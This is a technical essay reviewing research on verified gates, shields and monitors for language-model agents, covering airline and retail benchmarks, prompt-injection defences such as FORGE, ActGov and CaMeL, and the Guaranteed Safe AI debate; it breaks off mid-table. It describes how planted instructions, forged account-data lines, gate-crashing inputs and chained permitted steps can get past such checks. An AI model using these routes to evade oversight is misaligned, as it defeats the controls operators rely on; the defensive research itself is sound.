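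Simplex checks whether a command would keep a moving machine within the states that the simple controller can stabilise, and rejects any command that might not. It uses this test because it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the limits that the older design can handle.

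A shield corrects the learned system's choice or restricts it in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, shows how to build a shield automatically from a safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a shield replaces an action that breaks the rule with one that satisfies it.

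Shields also have to look beyond the next move. Suppose a warehouse cart can change its speed by at most one square per move, and it is travelling at three squares per move with five free squares before a wall. If it keeps its speed, it hits nothing on this move, but only two squares remain. Slowing to two squares on the next move uses them up, and on the move after that it can't go slower than one, so it hits the wall. A shield that checked only the next move would let the cart keep its speed at the start, when it still had room to stop.

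To prevent it, a program first marks every crash as bad. It then marks every state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that are certain to avoid the marked states, so it makes the cart brake while there is still room. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield should step in only when the system would otherwise be sure to break the rule.

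| Mechanism | What follows a forbidden choice | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The agent chooses again | A rule that code can evaluate |
| Simplex | A trusted controller takes over | A simple controller and the range of states it can handle |
| Shield | A safe action replaces the choice, or the agent had only safe options to begin with | A model of where each action can lead |

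In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better. Those agents worked in settings where engineers could model the effects of each action. An airline could copy Simplex by handing disputed cancellations to a hand-written procedure or a clerk, but a customer-service agent has no general equivalent of braking. Replacing "cancel the booking" with "refuse" is safe but may not help the customer, who perhaps wanted a different flight. Most checks on language-model agents therefore only allow or block an action, and the model has to work out what to do after a block.

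### Four gates on an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the booking tools don't enforce the airline's policy. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as short Python functions. The first blocks cancellations unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments allow them. The second checks baggage changes against the customer's allowance. The third blocks any change to the number of passengers, which the policy forbids, and the fourth blocks any change to a record that the agent hasn't read.

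The agent attempted all 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. It completed 74 of 250 attempts without the gates (29.6%) and 105 with them (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). It was also more consistent with the gates, solving 26% of the tasks on all five attempts instead of 8%. In a repeat test with 15 new random seeds per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points.

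The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it can't show that the gates would help with other tasks. The message sent with each rejection may also have helped the agent recover. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the gated rules more forcefully in the model's instructions would have worked as well.

A gate can affect a task only if it rejects something, which makes it possible to check where the gain came from.

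| Tasks | Number | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one gate rejected an action | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% | 19.2 |
| No gate rejected anything | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% | 5.0 |

Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives

$$\frac{26}{50} \times 19.2 + \frac{24}{50} \times 5.0 \approx 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4.$$

The 5-point gain in the 24 tasks where the gates rejected no action is probably due to chance, because the gates did nothing there and the confidence interval (−5.0 to 14.2) includes zero. The gates therefore account for about 10 of the 12.4 points.

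Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. All 161 of its rejections agreed with the benchmark's correct solutions, whereas the baggage gate was usually wrong. But success fell by only 2 points when they removed the cancellation gate from a set of five gates, so its contribution is less certain than they suggest. Another gate, which requires the agent to read a record first, may stop some of the same cancellations.

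The cancellation gate helps most clearly when a customer lies. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The lie doesn't affect the gate, which reads the booking time from the database. Across several settings with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the gated agent solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without gates solved it in at most one of 16.

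The same gates also helped a better model, gpt-5.2, raising its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. On the 18 tasks where a gate rejected something, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, while on the other 32 it fell by 2.5 points. Reddy and colleagues call the overall gain suggestive because they didn't replicate the run and the confidence interval for the gain starts at just 0.4 points.

It has some independent support, however. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, which checks each action against rules written in Datalog, a logical database language. On the same airline benchmark, though with a different simulated customer, FORGE raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.5% to 86.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate without FORGE, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The three models' average rose from 74.7% to 81.5%.

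The gain again came from cases where FORGE blocked an action. It blocked at least one in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and success in those 33 rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the whole 6.8-point improvement across all 150. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took only 0.72 milliseconds, and the average airline task took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1.

### Why the gates did little in retail

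Reddy and colleagues repeated their experiment on eight retail tasks from τ²-bench, and the number of successful attempts fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, and they attribute most of it to a programming error that caused a gate to block corrected requests.

The retail tools already enforce many of the company's rules. If the agent tries to cancel an order that has shipped, the tool returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. A gate can only block what the tool would already block. The tools have already reduced $v$ in the formula, so the gate has little to recover but can still cause false blocks. FORGE's results fit this explanation, since it raised average retail success only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

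The retail tools already contain hand-written checks, so this doesn't count against such checks. An airline that rewrote its booking tool to refuse ineligible cancellations would get the same protection as from a gate. The tool may be the better place for the rule, since the rule would then apply to every program and employee using it. Reddy and colleagues recommend either skipping redundant gates or putting the policy inside the tool.

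### Protection against planted instructions

Checks are more likely to reduce usefulness when they protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a document may contain an instruction to email confidential files to a stranger. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, tests agents on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, both with and without planted instructions.

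When there is no attack, an agent rarely takes an action that a verified check should stop, so $v$ is close to zero. The check can then do little except lower the success rate by blocking actions it should allow. How much it lowers the rate depends heavily on the rule.

FORGE expresses one possible rule like this:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. Reading an untrusted document or sending an email is allowed in itself. To determine what an action depends on, FORGE records which messages and tool results came before it, then traces the connections back.

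On AgentDojo, the FORGE team compared two other rules using GPT-4o. An information-flow rule blocks all consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content. It also blocks disclosures of confidential data to people who shouldn't have it. A provenance rule checks each action separately for whether the user requested its effect and where its target came from, so an agent that has read a suspicious email can still pay a bill the user told it to pay.

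*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns each proposed action into a short record with a fixed set of possible values. The record's entries include whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed policies then allow or block the action. A language model drafts the policies before deployment, and a solver checks them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that restricts the agent more heavily. A language model writes a complete program of tool calls before it sees any tool's output. When the program runs, CaMeL treats tool outputs as data and limits where untrusted data may go. An instruction planted in a tool's output can't add a step because the steps are already fixed.

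| Protection and model | Tasks completed without attack, unprotected | Same, protected | Successful attacks, unprotected | Same, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, provenance rule, GPT-4o | 83.7% | 62.5% | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, information-flow rule, GPT-4o | 83.7% | 33.2% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| CaMeL, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 20.4% | 6.1% | 0% |

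In the FORGE rows, both conditions include a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The two FORGE rules stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the broader one lowered task success by 29 more points. Both ran on the same enforcement system, so the difference must come from the rule. The average time per AgentDojo task rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 with FORGE's provenance rule and 10.2 with its information-flow rule.

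*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into statically verified gates, found the same advantage for narrower checks. Its gates reduced success on unattacked AgentDojo tasks by 8.3 points, or four of the 48 runs. A filter that chose the permitted tools once for the whole task reduced success by 20.8 points because it removed tools the agent needed, and 11.8% of attacks still succeeded against it.

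CaMeL's low scores warrant some caution because they come from rivals who adapted its code for their own comparisons. *SecureClaw* (2026), another such comparison, reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 unattacked AgentDojo tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points to one way an adaptation can go wrong. CaMeL has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs a description of the format, which AgentDojo doesn't supply. CaMeL's designers added these descriptions for their own tests, and a comparison that omits them would understate CaMeL's performance.

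The design does make the agent less flexible, though. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in a colleague's email, a program written before the agent opens the email can't contain the right steps. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on changeable tasks like this, and all the protected agents based on GPT-4o completed far fewer of them than the unprotected one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on this benchmark, CaMeL completed nothing with any of four models, although zeros across the board make it more likely that there was a problem with how CaMeL was adapted to the benchmark. CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for the undefended agent.

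ActGov did much better on AgentDyn. With Qwen3.6-flash, it completed 66.7% of the unattacked tasks, the same share as the unprotected agent, and with DeepSeek-v4-pro it completed 60.0% instead of 76.7%. But these policies had been refined on other attack cases from the same benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues used the policies developed for AgentDojo instead, all the attacks failed, but DeepSeek's success rate on AgentDyn dropped to 10.0%. A narrow envelope preserves the range of tasks an agent can do only where somebody has described what the agent will legitimately need to do.

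### A verified plan for a blocked agent

An agent also fails tasks when it can't find a valid next step after the check correctly blocks an action. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly triggered the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

A check can sometimes block an unauthorised action without stopping an agent from completing its task, if the refusal message is good enough. One test of FORGE used a group of agents that answer questions about drug side effects and need a supervisor's approval before opening a US Food and Drug Administration database. In 15 trials covering three questions, the agents opened the database 40 times without approval when FORGE was absent. With FORGE, they received a refusal, requested approval and tried again. They made no unauthorised accesses and still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials, but the average trial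 took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

For longer tasks, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a plan that a program has checked in advance. People first turn the company's policy into logical formulas, with help from a language model. Turning the airline policy into 24 formulas took a few hours.

1. A language model writes a plan for the request, using tested sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The plan lists stages, the action at each stage and the conditions for moving between them.
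2. A program verifier called Dafny checks every path through the plan. Each action must receive valid inputs, no path may get stuck, and every path must obey the formulas.
3. If the check fails, the model receives the error and repairs the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiments.
4. The agent carries out the request with the plan in front of it. As results come in, Soteria removes branches that no longer apply.
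5. Before each action, a monitor tests it against the formulas and blocks it if it would break one.

Suppose the agent tries to cancel a booking without checking whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The monitor blocks the cancellation and identifies the missing check. The plan also lists that check as the next step, so the agent runs it and tries again. If the record then shows that the customer booked 26 hours ago and has no other ground for cancelling, the plan's only remaining branch leads to a refusal. If a plan fails full verification, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the unproved rules.

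The agent doesn't have to follow the plan. If the customer also asks about another reservation, the agent can look it up, because that breaks no rule. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the actions in the plan, so it would block the same look-up. Strict mode is close to full control by a hand-written decision layer, except that a language model writes each plan as the request comes in.

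He and colleagues measured how many tasks each agent completed and how many it completed without breaking any formula. Soteria's agents did not break any. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and tasks | Unprotected: completed | Unprotected: completed within the rules | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
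| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, office and file tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria improved both compliance and completion. On the office and file tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks overall with Soteria than without it, but it completed more without breaking a rule. He et al. conclude that an agent can be made safer without becoming less useful. The office and file tasks are an exception, unless a task completed by breaking a rule has no value.

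Much of the retail gain comes from the plan's guidance. Unprotected Opus often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% under Soteria. An unverified plan might have helped with that too. In an airline test, GPT-5.4-mini with an unverified plan and no monitor succeeded within the rules 44% of the time. This rose to 46% when the plan was verified, 50% when sub-plans were added, and 60% when the monitor was added, which was the only step that brought violations to zero.

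Soteria's advantage over an ordinary rule-based monitor is also uncertain for the smaller model. Over five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the monitor, AgentSpec, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But agents using AgentSpec still broke an average of 4.4 rules per run, while those using Soteria broke none.

Planning is slower than checking because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Median planning time ranged from 0.4 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.7 seconds for Opus, and the slowest 1% of turns took several seconds. For Opus, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

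### What is proved and what is measured

The best evidence that gates raise task success comes from gates that nobody has formally verified. Reddy and colleagues checked theirs by comparing the rejections with the benchmark's solutions. The cancellation rule would be easy enough to verify, since the airline's four grounds and whether any segment has been flown are all yes-or-no entries, giving only 32 possible records. The engineer would also have to make the gate block the action if the gate crashes, because the existing gates let the action go ahead.

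The other systems offer stronger guarantees, each with its own assumptions. FORGE ensures that no action runs if the policy forbids it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts describe events correctly. Separately, the policy must match what its owner intended.

ActGov uses a solver called Z3 to look for a flaw in the policies before deployment. It searches for

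$$\exists r, v:\ \text{Domain}(r) \wedge P(r, v) \wedge \neg A(r, v),$$

where $r$ is a possible record of an action, $v$ is the decision to allow or block it, $P$ is the policy and $A$ is a safety requirement. In words, Z3 looks for a record on which the policy gives a decision that breaks the requirement. If no such record exists, the policy satisfies the requirement for every record in the domain. But a language model fills in some of the entries while the agent is running, including where an argument came from. If it gets one wrong, the policy can make the right decision about the record and the wrong one about the action. This may be how up to 0.7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDyn despite the proof.

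Dafny's proof for Soteria covers every path through a fully verified plan, provided the tools behave as described. The agent may leave the plan, so compliance depends on the monitor. The monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, so the score of zero violations follows from the design. That score reflects compliance with the airline's policy only if the formulas match the policy. He and colleagues corrected some wrongly written formulas and added missing ones while reviewing their results.

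None of these proofs covers whether the agent finishes the task, recovers from a block or treats the customer well. Researchers can only measure those on a sample of tasks, and the results change with the model. Attack success rates on a benchmark are also measurements, even when they are zero. If CaMeL stops 629 out of 629 attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, assuming real attacks resemble the ones in the test. In CapLite's much larger comparison, 20 out of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

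## What can a verified check on actions fail to prevent?

A proof about the airline's cancellation gate would show that the gate never allows a cancellation its rule forbids, but the airline could still cancel the wrong bookings. The rule might be incomplete, or the records might be false. Several permitted steps might together produce a result the airline wanted to forbid, or the agent might have a tool so general that nobody can list everything it does.

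### Exceptions nobody wrote down

Adding the missing condition about partly flown trips closes one gap in the airline's rule, but others are easy to think of. The passenger may have died, or the airline's website may have charged a customer twice for the same seat. However many conditions you write down, someone can think of another. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other.

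McCarthy was writing about the conditions an action needs to succeed, and no one can make a list of those complete by declaring it so. The airline's rule is a norm, so the airline can declare its list of grounds for a refund complete. That makes the rule definite, but a widow who asks for a refund will still be refused, which the airline probably didn't intend.

The airline can have the gate refuse everything its rule doesn't expressly allow. A missing ground for cancellation, such as a death, then causes a false block, which a clerk can correct. A missing restriction, such as the one on partly flown trips, is worse because the cancellation goes through without warning, so engineers should look hardest for missing restrictions. They can do this quite thoroughly when the rule is small. This gate allows only 15 of the 32 possible records, and someone who knows the business can read all 15.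 That person still has to notice whether the decision should depend on a fact the rule never mentions.

### Gates that block the wrong actions

A mistaken rule can also stop an agent from doing its job. Reddy and colleagues compared each airline gate's rejections with the benchmark's correct solutions and counted a rejection as a false block if the correct solution included the rejected action. The table also covers a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, which they left out of their main set.

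| Gate | Rejections | Correct | False blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Read the record first | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |

Formal verification might not have caught the error in the baggage gate, because an engineer who misreads the baggage policy can write the same misreading into the specification.

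Whether such a gate is worth keeping depends on the costs. Suppose a correct block saves $H$, a false block costs $C$, and a share $p$ of the gate's rejections is correct. The gate pays for itself if

$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For the baggage gate, the right-hand side is 40/2 = 20, so a wrong baggage change would have to be twenty times as harmful as a false block to justify the gate. That seems unlikely, because the airline can refund a baggage fee. For the gate that makes the agent read the record first, the ratio is only 20/70, or about 0.29.

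The cancellation gate's perfect record covers only rejections, so it wouldn't show whether the gate had allowed an ineligible cancellation. The 161 rejections also come from repeated runs on the same 50 tasks, so they represent far fewer than 161 different situations. Still, the comparison did reveal the baggage gate's problem, and an airline could run the same kind of audit on past conversations before letting a new gate block anything.

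Fear of false blocks also explains a design choice that weakens the guarantee. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead if a gate crashes, which is reasonable in an experiment on task success. But the most that anyone could then prove is

$$\Box\,(A\,\text{cancel}(R) \Rightarrow \text{passed}(R) \lor \text{crashed}(R)),$$

meaning that whenever the agent cancels, either the booking passed the check or the check crashed.

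The exception for crashes matters because code is most likely to crash on odd records, such as one with no fare class or a malformed date, and those are often the bookings whose eligibility is most in doubt. Someone who discovers an input that crashes the gate can also use it repeatedly to bypass the check. Blocking the action after a crash removes the exception but stops every cancellation during an outage. This is usually the better choice for actions that are hard to undo, especially if a clerk can take over.

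### False records and planted history

The fields a gate reads can be false, just as an agent's beliefs can. Customers can't change those fields by lying, but the agent might be able to change them. If it has a tool for correcting customer records, it could mark an uninsured booking as insured and then cancel it. The engineer therefore has to protect every field the gate relies on, as well as the cancellation itself.

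Rules that depend on the history of a conversation are easier to bypass, because outsiders write part of that history. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recordings of agents doing banking and office tasks. One of their rules flags a bank transfer unless the payee has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. When they added a single line, formatted like account data, to what the agent had read, the rule accepted the payee in 94% of the 403 attacks it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of 203 cases.

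The remedy was to trust a name only if it was returned by a look-up the agent had actually made. With this change, the planted line failed in every run, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before. On recordings without a planted line, the weaker and stronger versions gave identical results, so a test without an attacker would give no reason to prefer the stronger one. The stronger version still fails if an attacker controls the system that answers the look-up.

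The airline gates already have a form of this protection because they fetch the record themselves instead of relying on the conversation. They are still exposed to ordinary errors in the database, and the airline can estimate how common those are by auditing a sample of records.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the assistant may also upgrade tickets. A customer with an uninsured economy ticket, bought a month ago, isn't entitled to cancel. But holding a business-class ticket is one of the four grounds for cancelling, so the assistant could upgrade the booking, cancel it and refund the full amount. Both the upgrade and the cancellation pass their checks, and every record is true. The airline may never have considered whether to forbid this.

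A gate on each step is enough to prevent some unacceptable combinations of actions. Let $G$ be the set of acceptable states of the booking database. If the database starts in $G$ and the gate rejects every action that would take it outside $G$, the database stays in $G$ however many steps the agent takes. For example, a $200 limit on total compensation for a booking stops the agent from making ten $50 payments for that booking, which a $200 limit on each payment would allow.

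The upgrade trick gets past this argument if the database doesn't store a ticket's original class, since the upgraded booking then looks like any other business-class booking. The rule needs a memory:

$$\Box\,(A\,\text{cancel}(R) \Rightarrow \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{upgraded}(R)),$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier moment". This version would also block a customer who upgraded months ago for ordinary reasons, so the airline would probably limit it to upgrades in the past day or so. To check that, the gate must know when each event happened.

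Kekatos and colleagues tested how well rules about whole sequences of actions detect harmful behaviour. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device's settings. They then used MonPoly, a program that checks such rules, on recordings from existing benchmarks, so no agent was running and nothing was blocked.

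The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, 52.4% before the final harmful step and 17.7% only at that step. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 sequences in STAC, a collection of attacks in which each step looks harmless until the last one does the damage.

The rules also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack. In 100,000 runs, the rules would then flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 29,300 harmless runs, so roughly one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

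Data missing from the recordings explain much of this. In AgentDojo the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so none of the 6,899 recordings contains an approval. A rule meant to flag risky actions without approval so flagged every action it recognised as risky, and a list of keywords would have worked just as well. The recordings also lack clock times, so nobody could use them to test a rule like the airline's one-day limit.

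More information made the rules more selective. In banking, the rule about known payees flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs, while the general rule about moving money flagged 11. But detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Customer service is a better setting for such rules because the agent has to ask before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark, and found that the customer gave permission before a change in 52.5% of them. About 89% of the conversations contained a change, so the search found no permission in roughly two-fifths of the conversations with a change. In some of these, the agent probably broke the policy, while in others the customer may have agreed in words the search missed. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the recordings can't show how many attacks an approval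 rule would catch.

Even a verified monitor depends on the code that translates an agent's actions into a form the monitor can check. VeriMon, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, flagged the same STAC sequences as the ordinary version. But the translation code at first mistook unrelated Slack tools for approvals because their names contained the letters "ack". Fixing this and a related error raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. A proof about the monitor couldn't have found either error, because both occurred before the monitor received any input.

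### Tools that can do almost anything

The rules missed 136 of the STAC sequences, mostly because the last action, such as changing a calendar, was not one of the five kinds listed as risky. The program that sorted tools by name also agreed fully with a person's labels for only 47 of 54 tools.

A command line makes this much harder because it is a single tool that accepts any text, including instructions to write a new program and run it. There are endless ways to write a command that deletes a file, and computer scientists have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no procedure can determine what every program will do. A gate that searches commands for dangerous words will miss some harmful ones and block some harmless ones.

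The best reply is to restrict what the agent's commands can reach instead of checking the commands themselves. An airline could let its agent run any program on an isolated machine, keep the password for the booking system elsewhere, and make the booking system accept requests only through the gate. The engineer then has to check every connection out of the machine, but there are far fewer of those than possible commands. If the agent also needs the open web, each website it can contact is another way for information to leave. Restricting the agent to approved sites makes the list of connections manageable again but reduces the range of tasks it can do.

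The isolation also depends on software, which may have its own flaws. Formal verification has a good record on small components. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, cites an earlier DARPA project that tested verified components on real systems, including a helicopter built to carry a crew. The components, which included seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Ammann also notes that the effort required for proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

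### Can a proof cover effects in the world?

All these replies keep the proof close to software that the airline controls. Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the model. For the airline, that could mean a guarantee about how many passengers end up stranded, as well as about which bookings the agent cancels. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only reliable way to control very capable AI. They wanted machines that make DNA, for example, to run only when given a proof of safety.

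Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but that did not prove that the lander would land safely. Proving that a new virus can't harm people would be far harder. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology and adds that developing verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

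Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This makes the goal more reasonable, but the limit still depends on the model:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{model wrong}).$$

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The upper limit on the overall chance of failure is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

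Nora Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on that prediction if it is true. The model checker's stub for the airline works this way, since it allows every combination of facts in the record.

It is hard to make a cautious model useful. If a driving model allows for a pedestrian appearing anywhere at any moment, a car is provably safe only when it stays parked. Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds rejected the idea that anyone could build models of this kind that are both sound and informative enough for the hard cases. He thinks the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, but he called the wider programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair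 because the proposal was less than a year old.

In his reply in the same discussion, Omohundro describes a more modest proposal than the 2023 paper may suggest. He says he and Tegmark never proposed that a program should work out which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list, and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. Much as with the airline's gate, people decide what to permit, and the proof covers whether the machine keeps to their decision. This avoids most of Dickson's objection because it doesn't try to prove that the permitted sequences are harmless, though someone still has to stop attackers from physically bypassing the gatekeeper.

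### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The largest planned demonstration was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

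In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that he had stopped the part of the programme that would develop specialised AI. General models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity.

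A gatekeeper around one copy of a model offers little protection if attackers can use another copy without it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in her 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is "less likely".

The change postpones a test of Dickson's objection but doesn't confirm it, because none of these reasons is that the world proved too hard to model. Existing projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to build its models. But the programme's main demonstrations will now concern software, where Dickson also expects proofs to be useful. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing describes funding of £2.5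 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security product, which other teams will then attack. The next deadline is 31 October 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

### What a narrow envelope can promise if Dickson is right

If Dickson is right, the airline can't prove that its agent never harms a customer, but it can prove that no cancellation reaches the booking system unless the record showed one of the four grounds and no flown segment when the gate read it. This guarantee requires the booking system to accept cancellations only through the gate, the gate to block cancellations when it fails, and the computer to run the code correctly. It doesn't depend on how the language model reasons or what a customer tells the model. A more capable model would undermine the guarantee only by finding a way to bypass the gate or alter the record.

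The airline has to measure the errors that the check can't prevent. Suppose an audit finds that one in 1,000 bookings that look eligible for cancellation isn't. About ten of every 10,000 cancellations would be wrong, or more if customers learn which errors to exploit. This is an estimate, not a guarantee, but the airline can reduce the number of wrong cancellations by correcting its records, without understanding the model.

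A verified check is more useful for bookings than for physical actions. A booking is a record in the airline's database, so controlling changes to the database controls most of what matters. The same is true of bank balances and access rights. A check on a DNA synthesis machine can guarantee that it makes only approved sequences, but not what those sequences will do in a human body.

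## Can language models write the rules that are then verified?

Somebody has to write the airline's cancellation gate and rewrite it whenever the airline changes its policy. This labour is much of the case against authored layers. If a language model writes the rules and a separate program checks them, the authored layer needs less human labour as models improve.

But the saving is limited by how much a person still has to approve. Suppose a rule takes $w$ hours to write by hand and $a$ hours to approve. A model that writes rules instantly reduces the work by a factor of $(w+a)/a$. With two and a half hours of writing and half an hour of approval, the factor is 6, and no improvement in the model's writing can raise it.

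### Translating a hospital policy into Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's written instructions into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. In Cedar, the airline's rule could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
unless {
  resource.bookedWithin24h || resource.businessClass ||
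  resource.insured || resource.cancelledByAirline
};
```

Mondl and colleagues tested their system on an agent that works with electronic medical records. An earlier team had used GPT-5.2 to draft a safety policy of 88 rules for the agent, and had written checks by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues gave their system the same policy.

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the actions and data fields that rules may mention.
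2. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the tool definitions, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes candidate rules.
3. A "hard critic" made of ordinary code rejects syntax errors, fields missing from the schema, rules that have no effect, and rules that contradict each other. The model gets the errors back and may retry up to three times.
4. A "soft critic", which consists of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.
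5. A rule engine outside the language model applies the finished rules to each proposed action, and blocks the action if the engine itself fails.

Only the soft critic compares the rules with what the policy means, and its verdict is another model's opinion.

The paper claims its rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written checks but gives no total. Comments in the published rules describe the policy as 56 bullet points. By a rough count, 19 rules based on the policy's text address 17 of those points, or 30%. A bullet point may contain several rules, so this isn't directly comparable with 23 out of 88. Another 20 rules come from the earlier team's server code, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed into Cedar. Many of the missing points concern what the agent writes, such as not claiming success without checking, and Cedar can block tool calls but can't judge text.

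Some of the points that did get a rule changed in translation.

| Written policy | Formal rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
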